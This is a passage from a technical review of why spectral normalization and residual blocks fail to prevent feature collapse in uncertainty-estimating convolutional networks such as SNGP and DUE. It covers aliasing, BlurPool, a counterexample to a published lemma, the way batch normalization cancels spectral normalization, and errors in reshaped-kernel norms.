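| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fast wave | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

Keeping only the even positions turns both waves into 1, 0, −1, 0, so two signals that were 2.8 apart become identical.

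The general rule for a signal of N samples, with X(k) as its Fourier coefficient at frequency k, is

Y(k) = ½ · [X(k) + X(k + N/2)]

Each frequency of the decimated signal Y is the average of two frequencies of the original, one below the limit and one above it. In two dimensions, four frequencies merge into one. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the two-dimensional formula and calls the three extra terms alias replicas.

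If neither of two signals has content at or above the limit, the second term is zero and decimation keeps them apart. The distance between them shrinks by a constant factor, which is 2 for images at stride 2, although Smith describes it as perfectly preserved. The shrinkage is harmless because it does not change which images are closest to one another.

When a signal contains frequencies above the limit, decimation can destroy coarse differences as well as fine ones. The signals 5, 7, 5, 7 and 5, 5, 5, 5 have means that differ by 1, which is a difference at frequency zero, the coarsest possible. Keeping only the first and third samples gives 5, 5 for both signals, because the fast alternation in the first aliases to a constant −1, which cancels the difference in the means.

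### What BlurPool changes

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to remove the fast waves with a low-pass filter before decimating. Zhang's BlurPool layer applies a small blur and then decimates. To convert a strided convolution, one runs it at stride 1, applies the activation, and then applies BlurPool. For max pooling, the blur goes between the maximum and the decimation.

Zhang's example uses the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary max pooling turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the signal by one position first gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring with weights (1, 2, 1)/4 before decimation changes these outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which reduces the distance between them from 1.4 to 0.5.

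The next table shows what fraction of a wave passes through each filter whose weights Zhang gives, at three frequencies in cycles per sample.

| Filter | Weights | Slow wave (1/8) | At the limit (1/4) | Fast wave (3/8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rectangle-2 | 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Triangle-3 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Binomial-5 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

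Rectangle-2 is ordinary average pooling, which therefore already suppresses some aliasing, as *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) also notes.

Plain decimation merges the slow and fast waves from the earlier example, while the triangle filter leaves them 1.0 apart. But the filter also leaves the fast wave only 0.2 from a blank signal, compared with 1.4 under plain decimation. The filter changes which signals become hard to tell apart, but the layer still halves the number of dimensions. Smith acknowledges that filtering does not reduce the amount of feature collapse. Its advantage is that the loss becomes predictable, because the only signals that merge are those that differ only in fine detail.

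Zhang measured stability under small shifts and did not study uncertainty. On ImageNet, the three filters made a ResNet-50 more likely to give two shifted copies of an image the same class, by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. A later revision of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports a smaller benefit under a different test protocol. Networks with these filters were stable on images similar to the training data, but on atypical images a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class up to 20% of the time. An uncertainty detector has to work on atypical images in particular, so the benefits measured on ordinary test photographs may overstate how much the filters help it.

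### Several channels can keep what one channel loses

In practice, a strided layer has many output channels, and each channel's kernel mixes a frequency and its alias in different proportions. Two channels give two equations for the two unknowns X(k) and X(k + N/2), which may be enough to recover both.

Suppose a layer with stride 2 reads a signal in pairs (a, b). If one channel computes (a + b)/√2 and another computes (a − b)/√2, the layer preserves every distance exactly. If both channels compute (a + b)/2, the layer gives the same output for any two signals whose pairs have the same sums. Both layers have spectral norm 1, so spectral normalization scales them identically, but the lower bound L1 is 1 for the first layer and 0 for the second.

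*Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) studies such layers with frame theory, the mathematics of redundant representations. A linear layer's frame bounds are the squares of its constants L1 and L2. *Aliasing in Convnets* adapts an existing estimate of these bounds to strided convolutions with one-dimensional kernels and proposes regularizing networks by suppressing aliasing. This addresses the lower bound directly, but only for the linear part of a layer.

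### The strided skip connection

The residual-block theorem assumes a skip connection that carries x unchanged. A block that shrinks its feature map cannot have one, because x and the branch's output would have different sizes. Such blocks usually have a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 on the skip instead. It mixes the channels at every second position in each direction, so it never uses three quarters of the positions. At the first such block of the Wide ResNet, the skip uses only 40,960 of the 163,840 incoming numbers.

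If A is the matrix of this convolution and a is the Lipschitz constant of the branch, the theorem's lower bound becomes

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ ‖A(x − y)‖ − a · ‖x − y‖

When x and y differ only at the ignored positions, the first term on the right is zero and the bound is negative. The difference can still reach the output through the branch, because its overlapping 3×3 kernels cover every position. But in a residual block the skip is supposed to carry the difference, and limiting the branch only restricts the only remaining path. Plain decimation on the skip also causes aliasing, as *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* points out.

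Smith expects the 1×1 convolution to make collapse less likely because it spreads the information over more channels, but gives no proof. The extra channels can preserve the input at the positions the stride keeps, unless the weights cancel it, but they cannot restore the input at the positions the stride skips.

For their theory and experiments, Smith and colleagues replace this convolution with BlurPool and add channels of zeros to match the branch's width. The new skip weakens low frequencies, though they describe it as an identity on them. Their description would hold for an ideal filter, which passes everything below the limit and nothing above it. With BlurPool's binomial filter, a wave just below the limit keeps about a quarter of its size, or 6% if it is near the limit in both directions of the image. If the skip passes a fraction b of a wave, the guarantee can fall from 1 − a to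 b − a, which is negative for most realistic branches. This weaker guarantee affects only the two blocks that shrink the feature map.

### The frequency argument

Smith and colleagues weaken the goal from preserving every distance to preserving the distance between blurred images. Let H be an ideal low-pass filter with some cutoff. Their Theorem 2 concerns a block f(x) = x + g(x) in which every convolution in the branch g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. It claims that for some constant L below 1,

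‖H(f(x)) − H(f(y))‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖H(x) − H(y)‖

as long as low frequencies dominate the difference between the two inputs wherever the branch applies a ReLU. Low frequencies dominate if the band below the cutoff contains at least as much of the difference's spectrum, in total magnitude, as any other band of the same size. The argument has four steps.

1. A convolution (with wrap-around borders) multiplies each frequency by its own factor and does not mix frequencies. If its spectral norm is below 1, all these factors are below 1, so it shrinks the low-frequency distance.
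2. A ReLU multiplies the image by a mask that is 1 where the image is positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two images is equivalent to convolving their spectra, so a ReLU does mix frequencies.
3. Lemma 2 claims that a ReLU nevertheless never increases the low-frequency distance when low frequencies dominate the difference.
4. The branch can then cancel at most a fraction L of the low-frequency distance, and the reverse triangle inequality gives the result, as in the ordinary residual-block theorem.

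Low frequencies pass through filtered decimation, so the guarantee can continue from block to block past the layers that shrink the feature maps. This requires a low-pass filter just before each decimation, which Smith explicitly assumes. A standard Wide ResNet has no such filter, so aliases can cancel coarse differences, as in the example with 5, 7, 5, 7.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would protect only a small part of each image. The frequency cutoff has to be low enough for the final feature map to represent everything below it. In the Wide ResNet this map has 8×8 positions, so the guarantee covers only an 8×8 version of the image, or 192 of its 3,072 numbers. ResNet-50 ends with 7×7 maps, which leaves 147 of 150,528 numbers. Global average pooling then keeps only the zero frequency of each channel, so the theorem could guarantee only that two images with different average colours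 get different features.

Trained networks use the ReLU to pass on more than the average colour. The fine stripes 1, −1, 1, −1 have a mean of 0, but a ReLU turns them into 1, 0, 1, 0, with a mean of 0.5. A channel that responds to stripes can therefore convert them into a higher average, which remains after any amount of blurring and pooling. Converting fine detail into coarse signal is useful for recognition, but it is a problem for Lemma 2, which states that this conversion cannot increase the low-frequency distance.

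### The error in the proof

The proof of Lemma 2 starts from a correct fact about non-negative spectra. Convolving such a spectrum with non-negative weights that sum to 1 replaces each band's content with a weighted average over shifted bands. If the low band starts with the most content, none of these averages can exceed that amount.

Real spectra consist of complex numbers, which can cancel or reinforce one another, so the proof replaces them with their magnitudes. Let M be the spectrum of the mask, V the spectrum of the difference between the two images, and Z = M ∗ V the result of convolving them. Smith and colleagues write |Z| = |M| ∗ |V|. In general, only an inequality holds:

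|Z| ≤ |M| ∗ |V|

The two sides are equal only if all the terms in each sum have the same phase. The proof needs equality because it concerns the low band's share of the total, which can rise when high frequencies cancel. The proof also applies a fact about sums of magnitudes to Euclidean lengths, which depend on sums of squares.

The following counterexample, which is not from the literature, shows that the lemma is false. Two images x and y have the values x = 4 and y = 1 on a randomly chosen half of the pixels, and x = −2 and y = −1 on the rest. The block computes x − (2/3) · ReLU(x). Its branch is a ReLU followed by a 1×1 convolution with weight −2/3, so the branch is a contraction with Lipschitz constant 2/3. H passes only the zero frequency, which is the mean.

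| | x | y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen half of the pixels | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Other half | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean before the block | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean after the ReLU alone | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean after the block | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

According to Lemma 2, the ReLU cannot increase the difference between the means, but the ReLU raises this difference from 1 to 1.5. According to Theorem 2, the block must preserve at least a third of the difference, but it preserves none.

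The difference image satisfies the condition on the spectrum. Its pixels have a mean of 1 and vary by 2 above and below it, and this variation is spread at random over all the nonzero frequencies. In a 32×32 image, the zero frequency has a magnitude of 1,024, while the others typically have magnitudes of about 60 and rarely exceed 200.

The increase comes from how the mask matches the difference. The mask passes half the pixels, which alone would pass on half the mean difference, or 0.5. But it passes exactly the pixels where the difference is 2 above its mean, and that excess adds another 1.0. In the spectrum, many small terms with matching phases add up at the zero frequency.

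The failure also occurs when the filter passes more than the mean. At the cutoff for a network with two stride-2 layers, the filter passes one sixteenth of the frequencies, and the block reduces the low-frequency distance to about 22% of its original value on average, while the theorem would guarantee at least 33%. The low frequencies still dominate at this cutoff by squared magnitude, but whether they dominate by unsquared magnitude depends on the random arrangement.

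A similar result does hold if the low frequencies contain enough of the difference between x and y. Let ρ be their share of the squared distance, and let a again be the branch's Lipschitz constant. Filtering never lengthens a vector, so the low-frequency part of the branch's change is at most a · ‖x − y‖, which equals a/√ρ times the low-frequency distance. The block therefore preserves at least a fraction 1 − a/√ρ of the low-frequency distance. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, this fraction is 0.47. With a = 0.9, the bound is positive only if ρ is above 0.81, whereas ρ is 0.2 in the counterexample. ρ would have to stay above the threshold at every block.

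Smith's thesis is a later version of the paper, which was then under review for a conference. The thesis works out the proof in two dimensions and adds the lemma on moving decimation, but it repeats the incorrect equality, which it justifies by the definition of convolution. The research group's page lists the paper by Smith and colleagues only as a preprint and mentions no correction.

### What the experiments tested

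The conclusion of a theorem with a faulty proof may still hold for the images and networks people use. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets and tested both the condition on the spectrum and the conclusion about low-frequency distances. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST, they trained a small 10-layer network with 25 random seeds. On CIFAR-10, they trained WRN-28-10 with 5 seeds. They repeated each experiment at c = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 3, 6 and 9, and without normalization.

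| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds for input images | 80% | 86% | 66% |
| Condition holds for intermediate feature maps | 18–71% | 18–54% | 17–95% |
| Conclusion holds, c below 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conclusion holds, c of 3 or more, or no normalization | 55–100% | 85–100% | 100% |

The ranges cover every layer and coefficient in each group. The condition fails for most feature maps in the early layers of the two small networks and in several early blocks of the large one, so the theorem could not explain the results even if its proof were correct. Smith acknowledges this gap and attributes the success despite it to the condition being a worst-case one that is stricter than necessary.

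The tests of the condition also differ from the theorem, because they examine the spectrum of single images and feature maps rather than of the difference between two inputs. A single photograph has a large mean brightness, which makes it easier for the low frequencies to dominate, and subtracting another photograph removes much of that mean. Smith's thesis adds a plot of difference images from CIFAR-10, in which most of the power does lie in the low frequencies. The test must also have used a narrower band than the theory prescribes. At the prescribed cutoff, the filter would pass everything on the last 8×8 maps, and the condition would hold there for every image, but the reported rate for the last block is between 74% and 95%.

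The high success rates for the conclusion are hard to interpret because the paper and the thesis each describe the test in two ways. When they introduce the question, they ask whether

‖H(g(x)) − H(g(y))‖ < ‖H(x) − H(y)‖

which is what the theorem needs. When they describe the procedure, they compute whether

‖g(H(x)) − g(H(y))‖ < ‖H(x) − H(y)‖

In the second version, the images are blurred before they enter the branch. By definition, any contraction passes this test for every pair of different blurred images. If the code followed this version, the 100% for c below 1 confirms only that normalization made the branches contractions and is not evidence about the theorem.

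For larger coefficients, networks don't automatically pass either version of the test. The rates were lowest in the first block on MNIST, where the conclusion held for 69% of pairs at c = 3, 55% at c = 6, 61% at c = 9 and 60% without normalization. The paper reports standard errors of 0.26 to 0.31 for these rates, but they are presumably standard deviations, because the standard error of a mean of 25 values between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.1. If so, networks that differed only in their random seed must have varied widely, with some passing for nearly all pairs and others for few.

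On CIFAR-10 the conclusion held for every tested pair, with or without normalization. This is encouraging for trained networks in general but gives no reason to prefer normalized ones. Networks with large coefficients often failed the test early in training and passed it later, which Smith and colleagues could not explain. Smith concludes that the Lipschitz constant may matter less in practice than the proof implies and that some other property of the architecture may be responsible.

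Both versions of the test are also easy to pass. A branch passes even if it cancels 99% of the low-frequency difference, leaving only 1% after the block. The pairs come from the dataset the network was trained on, so the test does not compare a familiar image with an unfamiliar one. When Smith and colleagues used optimization to search for failures, they did find coarse changes to an image that barely moved its features.

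The tested networks also differ from those in SNGP and DUE. Smith and colleagues used BlurPool both on the skips and in every convolution that shrinks the feature map. They also moved batch normalization from the branches to between the blocks, because training was difficult when they limited its Lipschitz constant in the branches. They report that accuracy remained competitive. But the results are weak evidence about a standard Wide ResNet, whose downsampling skips drop three quarters of the positions and which has no filters to remove high frequencies. Adding low-pass filters after every residual block would enforce the condition on the spectrum, but the networks were much less accurate with them.

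### Aliasing and collapse in recent work

*Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that most networks still shrink their feature maps without first removing high frequencies. It measures the share of a feature map's power above the Nyquist limit and finds that accuracy in labelling image regions falls as this share rises. In *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021), deeper feature maps contained more high-frequency energy in all three networks compared, including a ResNet-101. This fits the finding that low frequencies dominate less often in feature maps than in input images, although in the CIFAR-10 network this dominance was least common in the early blocks and recovered later.

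Removing aliasing would not stop training from merging the features of different images. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to neural collapse, in which the features of all training images of a class converge to nearly the same point. Neural collapse can also occur in intermediate layers. The paper measures neural collapse to judge whether a network trained without spectral normalization has suffered feature collapse.

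Recent work still uses the original justification and large coefficients. *probly* (2026) runs SNGP with a spectral-norm bound of 6 and describes the bound as a way to make feature distances approximately reflect input distances. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes that spectral normalization makes its feature extractor bi-Lipschitz. It also offers a variant that appends the raw input to the features. This guarantees a lower bound of at least 1 whatever the rest of the network does, because the appended copy preserves the whole difference between two inputs. For images, however, the copy also brings back the pixel distances that the feature extractor was meant to replace.

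## What does batch normalization do to the bound?

Batch normalization rescales every channel of a feature map by a factor set during training, so a branch can stretch distances many times over even if all its convolutions have small spectral norms. In a Wide ResNet, batch normalization also cancels the spectral normalization of half the convolutions in the branches.

### The layer and its Lipschitz constant

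For each channel i, batch normalization subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ_i and adds a learned shift β_i:

output_i = γ_i · (x_i − mean_i) / √Var_i + β_i

At inference, after training has ended, the mean and variance are fixed numbers, usually running averages over the training batches. When two inputs x and y pass through the layer, the mean and the shift are the same for both and drop out of the difference. Only x_i − y_i remains, multiplied by γ_i / √Var_i. The absolute value of this factor is the channel's gain. Since the layer multiplies each channel by its own factor and does not mix channels, its Lipschitz constant is the largest gain, as Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derived:

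L = max |γ_i| / √Var_i

A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a γ of 1 has a gain of 10. If two feature maps differ only in that channel, the layer moves them ten times as far apart. The layer's lower constant is its smallest gain.

Implementations add a small number to the variance, often 0.00001, to avoid dividing by zero. This caps the gain at about 316 times |γ_i|, which is too high to help.

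### Training mode

During training, a batch normalization layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch instead of the running averages, so an image's output depends on the other images in the batch. The layer is no longer a function of one input, so a per-input Lipschitz constant isn't defined.

For example, a batch might hold two inputs of one number each, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The batch (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the layer turns it into (−1, 1). It turns (1, 1.2) and (101, 103) into almost exactly the same output. Inputs 0.2 apart and inputs 2 apart both end up about 2 apart, and adding 100 to the whole batch doesn't change the output.

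A single image has much less influence in larger batches. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE with batches of 128 images. On a 32×32 feature map, each channel's statistics come from 131,072 values, and one image supplies less than 1% of them. But if a deployed network remained in training mode and received a batch of only unfamiliar images, the layer would give each channel the same mean and variance as for familiar images. That would remove some of the evidence that a detector relies on. A bound on distances therefore makes sense only in inference mode, when the statistics are fixed.

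### How the layer cancels spectral normalization

Suppose that batch normalization follows a convolution without a bias term.

1. Spectral normalization divides the convolution's weights by some number k.
2. Every output of the convolution shrinks by the factor k, and so do the mean and standard deviation of each channel.
3. Batch normalization subtracts the smaller mean and divides by the smaller standard deviation. The factor k cancels, and the output is the same as before.

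The convolution's norm has fallen by the factor k, but the gain of the next layer has risen by the same factor, so the two layers together stretch distances as much as before. A ReLU between them doesn't change this, because scaling its input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The cancellation is not quite exact, because the running averages take time to adjust to the new weights and the small number added to the variance does not shrink with them.

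Spectrally normalizing such a convolution can still affect training. Gouk and colleagues mention an earlier finding that weight decay, which also shrinks weights, changes the effective learning rate in networks with batch normalization but does not regularize them. Spectral normalization probably has a similar effect on a convolution that precedes batch normalization, so an experiment could find a benefit from it even if it doesn't limit how far the network stretches distances.

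The order of the layers determines which convolutions lose their normalization. Gouk and colleagues describe the most common residual branch as two convolutions, each with batch normalization and a ReLU in front of it. The Wide ResNet uses this order:

norm 1 → ReLU → conv 1 → norm 2 → ReLU → conv 2 → addition to x

Here norm 2 cancels the spectral normalization of conv 1. Nothing rescales the output of conv 2 before the addition, so limiting conv 2 does reduce the branch's output relative to x. The next block's norm 1 rescales the whole sum, so it cannot restore the old proportion. In the original ResNet order, which ResNet-50 uses, batch normalization follows every convolution in the branch, including the last one, and cancels the spectral normalization of all of them.

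The table shows one Wide ResNet branch with the same underlying weights at different coefficients c. In this example, norm 1 has a gain of 1, every γ in norm 2 is 1, and all output channels of conv 1 have the same standard deviation.

| | No spectral normalization | c = 3 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of conv 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of its output | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
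| Gain of norm 2 | 6.7 | 10 | 33 |
| Spectral norm of conv 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Product of the constants | 135 | 90 | 27 |

Batch normalization raises the product at c = 0.9 from 0.81 to 27, so the residual-block theorem no longer gives a positive lower bound.

A convolution with a spectral norm of 3 can have outputs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spectral norm measures how much the convolution stretches inputs in the direction it stretches most, and typical inputs may lie mainly in directions that it stretches far less. Batch normalization divides the outputs by their standard deviation, so when that is small, it also amplifies the direction that the convolution already stretches most.

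A small γ would keep the gains low, but nothing forces training to produce one. Suppose the inputs to conv 1 are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.58, as standard normal values do after a ReLU. Each output channel then has a standard deviation of 0.58 times the length of its weight vector. After norm 2, the combined weight vector has length |γ_i| / 0.58, whatever the original weights were. A matrix's spectral norm is at least the length of its longest row, so conv 1 and norm 2 together have a constant of at least 1.7 times the largest |γ_i|, at any coefficient c. Real feature maps are correlated, which can make the constant smaller, but spectral normalization still does not control it.

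Normalizing a convolution outside the branches can even weaken the guarantee. If spectral normalization divides the network's first convolution by 3, the signal x on the first skip connection shrinks to a third of its size. Inside the branch, Norm 1 restores the signal to its old size, so the branch's output stays as large as before. The output is therefore three times as large relative to x, and the branch's Lipschitz constant triples.

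### Multiplying the constants can overstate the problem

At inference, conv 1 and norm 2 are both linear apart from a shift, so they can be merged into one convolution. Suppose conv 1 leaves one channel unchanged and multiplies another by 0.1, and norm 2 then multiplies them by 1 and 10. The product of the two layers' Lipschitz constants is 10, but the merged layer leaves both channels unchanged and has a constant of 1.

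A large gain is therefore harmless if it only compensates for a channel that the convolution made small. A valid bound would use the spectral norm of the merged layer. SNGP and DUE don't compute this norm, because they apply spectral normalization to each convolution separately.

### Evidence that the cancellation happens

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) report an experiment that fits this account. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the networks' curvature. Curvature here means how quickly the loss gradient changes as the input moves, relative to the gradient's size.

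| Network | Average curvature | Average gradient size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 271 | 19.7 | 77.4% |
| Spectral normalization of convolutions only | 359 | 23.9 | 77.6% |
| Limit on batch normalization only | 66 | 20.9 | 77.3% |

Spectrally normalizing the convolutions did not reduce curvature, even though the method was designed for the true norm of a convolution and set that norm to 1. Srinivas and colleagues write that the batch normalization layers "presumably" compensated. Limiting batch normalization alone reduced curvature by three quarters.

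Curvature and average gradient size are indirect evidence about distances, and neither measures the lower bound L1. The curvature of the unmodified network has a reported spread of 75 over two runs, so the apparent increase from 271 to 359 may be chance. The average gradient size is closer to a measure of local stretching, and it did not decrease under either limit.

### The gains in trained networks

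Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the gains in 15 Wide ResNets they had trained with an ordinary output layer and no spectral normalization. The gains reached about 12, and 95% of them were above 1.

Since a layer's Lipschitz constant is its largest gain, this implies that almost every layer has a constant above 1. WRN-28-10, the size that van Amersfoort and colleagues use for DUE, has about 9,000 channels in 25 batch normalization layers. Five percent of those channels is about 450, fewer than the four narrowest layers contain, so they could fill at most three layers. If the 15 networks were this size, an average one must have had at least 22 layers with a constant above 1.

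The measurement does not show whether the branches were contractions, because it includes the gains but not the norms of the neighbouring convolutions. For example, a gain of 12 next to a convolution with a norm of 0.05 gives a product of 0.6, which is below 1.

It also leaves open how large the gains are in networks trained with spectral normalization. The cancellation suggests that they would be larger after conv 1, because dividing the weights by k multiplies the gain by k. But training under a constraint also changes the weights and γ, so the values from unconstrained networks cannot simply be scaled up.

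The results weaken one argument for a large coefficient. Liu and colleagues make c adjustable partly because batch normalization can rescale the Lipschitz constant of the branch. But adjusting c for conv 1 has almost no effect on the branch, because norm 2 cancels it. For conv 2, where c does have an effect, gains above 1 require a smaller coefficient. With a gain of 10 in norm 2 and a constant of 1 for each of norm 1 and conv 1, the norm of conv 2 would have to stay below 0.1 to keep the product below 1, whereas SNGP's image experiments set c to 6.

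### Channels that disappear

A gain near zero does no harm inside a branch, unlike on the main path through the network. It only stops the branch from using that channel, and the skip connection still carries the channel forward. The small gain may even reduce the branch's Lipschitz constant.

On the main path, no skip connection goes around the batch normalization layer. Suppose two feature maps differ only in one channel, by a distance of 5, and this channel has a standard deviation of 1 and a γ of 0.001. The layer reduces the distance to 0.005. If γ is zero, the two feature maps become identical.

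The standard Wide ResNet has a batch normalization layer on its main path after the last block, followed by a ReLU and the final pooling. The ReLU can map different inputs to the same output even when all the gains are large. A small γ also shrinks the differences between inputs in its channel. Training may not preserve a channel that doesn't help separate the training classes, even though that channel might separate an unfamiliar image from them.

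Limiting the largest gain can also shrink the smallest one, because the usual procedure divides every γ value by the same number. If a layer has gains of 12 and 0.6 and the limit is 3, the procedure divides both by 4, which leaves 3 and 0.15. Reducing only the larger gain to 3 would meet the same limit and keep the smaller one at 0.6.

### Limiting γ

SNGP's published training algorithm normalizes only the weight matrices, which leaves the batch normalization gains free. Van Amersfoort and colleagues likewise describe SNGP as normalizing only the convolutions, and in DUE they limit batch normalization too. Any implementation of DDU that limits only the convolutions also leaves the gains free.

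DUE's limit follows the method of Gouk and colleagues, who check the layer's Lipschitz constant after each weight update. If the constant exceeds a chosen limit, they scale γ down to bring it within the limit. They compute the constant from a moving average of the variance because the variance of a single batch is noisy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that noise in this average can make training unstable, so they smooth the average by setting its momentum to 0.99.

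The limit restores some of the effect of normalizing conv 1, because the gain of norm 2 can no longer grow without bound to make up for smaller weights. In the example with c = 3, the gain of norm 2 would fall from 10 to 3, and the product of the constants from 90 to 27.

This is still far from a contraction. The branch has two convolutions and two batch normalization layers, so with a limit of 3 on each, its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 3⁴ = 81. The lower bound in the theorem becomes 1 − 81 = −80, which guarantees nothing. The upper bound is 82 per block, or about 10²³ over 12 blocks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues correctly state that limiting batch normalization bounds the network's upper Lipschitz constant, but feature collapse depends on the lower one.

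The lower bound is positive only if the product of all four limits is below 1. If each limit is 0.95 and the norm estimates are right, the branch constant is at most 0.81.

The accuracy results show that looser limits are acceptable. Gouk and colleagues compared batch normalization alone with batch normalization plus a limit on the spectral norm of every layer.

| Network and dataset | Batch normalization | With the limit added |
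|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 64.2% | 70.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 79.0% |

The limit improved accuracy in all four cases, most in VGG19, a network without skip connections. DUE, which also has a different output layer, reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.2% for a standard Wide ResNet. In both papers the limit was a setting to tune for accuracy, so these results do not show that a network can train well when every limit is below 1.

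### Why a limit of 1 is hard to train with

Srinivas and colleagues tried a limit of 1. They used batch normalization without a learned scale or shift, so each gain was 1 divided by the channel's standard deviation, and then divided the layer by its largest gain. The networks tended to diverge or failed to train, so the researchers concluded that training needs the scale that batch normalization introduces.

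Capping batch normalization's gain at 1 likely makes signals fade. A convolution with a spectral norm of 1 may shrink a typical signal to a tenth of its size, because typical inputs do not lie in the direction it stretches most. Ordinary batch normalization restores the size afterwards. With the cap it cannot, so two such convolutions in a row shrink the signal to a hundredth of its original size.

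Srinivas and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed limit with a ceiling that each layer learns, and added a small penalty on the ceiling's logarithm to the training loss. A layer's gains change only if the largest exceeds the ceiling, in which case they all shrink by the same factor until the largest equals the ceiling. For example, channels with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 have gains of 10, 2 and 0.5, which a ceiling of 4 reduces to 4, 0.8 and 0.2.

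They describe this as equivalent to clipping the standard deviation from below, but their formula and code scale the whole layer by one factor. Clipping each channel's standard deviation at 0.25 would give gains of 4, 2 and 0.5. The upper constant is the same, but the lower constant is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

Networks with the learned ceilings, normalized convolutions and a smoother activation function trained well and reached 77.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the unmodified network. But Srinivas and colleagues wanted to reduce curvature, not preserve distances. Their convolutions have a norm of 1 and their ceilings are meant to be at least 1, so these limits do not make the branches contractive.

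Their method and that of Gouk and colleagues both calculate the limit from running averages, but during training the layer uses the current batch's statistics. If a batch has an unusually small variance, the gain can temporarily exceed the limit. This does not affect the bound at inference, when the layer also uses the running averages.

### Moving the layer or removing it

Another remedy is to move batch normalization from the branches to the main path between the blocks. There it rescales the skip connection and the branch's output together, so the branch's Lipschitz constant depends only on the convolutions, and batch normalization cannot cancel the limits on them.

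The drawback is that each of these layers now directly affects the network's lower bound. If the gains range from 0.5 to 2, each layer can halve one distance and double another. Over 12 blocks, the lower bound falls by a factor of 4,096, and the ratio L2/L1 grows by a factor of about 17 million. If a channel's γ is zero, that channel disappears from the main path.

In their frequency argument, Smith and colleagues treat batch normalization as harmless because it multiplies all frequencies in a channel by the same number, apart from a shift in the mean. This is correct within one channel, but the layer can still shrink the distance between two images. Their theorem for a single block avoids the issue inside a branch by assuming that the whole branch, including batch normalization, is a contraction. When batch normalization layers sit between the blocks, a guarantee for the whole network must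 also include their smallest gains.

Removing batch normalization eliminates both the cancellation and the unknown gains, but it can reduce accuracy. For VGG19 with a limit on every layer, Gouk and colleagues report 57.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without batch normalization and 70.2% with it. All their Wide ResNets use batch normalization, so the experiments don't show how removing it would affect a residual network's accuracy.

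Small residual networks can work without batch normalization. For the medical prediction task, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a residual network with three layers of 200 units, and their description mentions dropout but not batch normalization. They set the spectral normalization coefficient to 0.95 on every layer, which is low enough to make the residual branches contractions.

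## How wrong is the spectral norm of a reshaped convolution kernel?

The residual-block theorem requires the true spectral norm of every convolution in a branch. Many programs instead compute the norm of a much smaller matrix, which for a 3×3 convolution with stride 1 can be too low by a factor of up to 3. Power iteration, the procedure that estimates either norm, lowers the result further. Both errors let a convolution's true norm exceed its ceiling, so setting the coefficient c below 1 does not ensure that a branch is a contraction.

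### Two matrices for one layer

A convolution is linear, so there is a matrix T that turns the list of all its input values into the list of all its output values. Each row of T holds the kernel's weights for one output channel at one position, with zeros for the inputs that the kernel does not reach from there. For a row of four pixels, a kernel (a, b, c) and zeros beyond the edges (zero padding), T is

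| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | c | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | c | 0 |
| 0 | a | b | c |
| 0 | 0 | a | b |

With circular padding, the kernel wraps around to the opposite edge, which puts an a in the top right corner and a c in the bottom left.

The Lipschitz constant of the layer is the spectral norm of T, but T is too large to handle directly. For a convolution from 160 to 160 channels on a 32×32 grid, in the first group of the Wide ResNet, T has about 27 billion entries. The usual shortcut is to reshape the kernel alone into a matrix R with one row per output channel and c_in · k² columns, where c_in is the number of input channels and k is the width of the kernel. For the same layer, R has 160 rows and 1,440 columns.

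Multiplying R by a k×k patch of the input, taken across all channels and written as a vector, gives the layer's output at that position. The norm of R is therefore the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a single patch. It does not account for the overlap between neighbouring patches. Gouk and colleagues object that nobody had shown when the norm of R is close to that of T, and the two were very different for every random single-filter kernel they tried.

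### How far apart the two norms can be

For stride 1, the two norms satisfy

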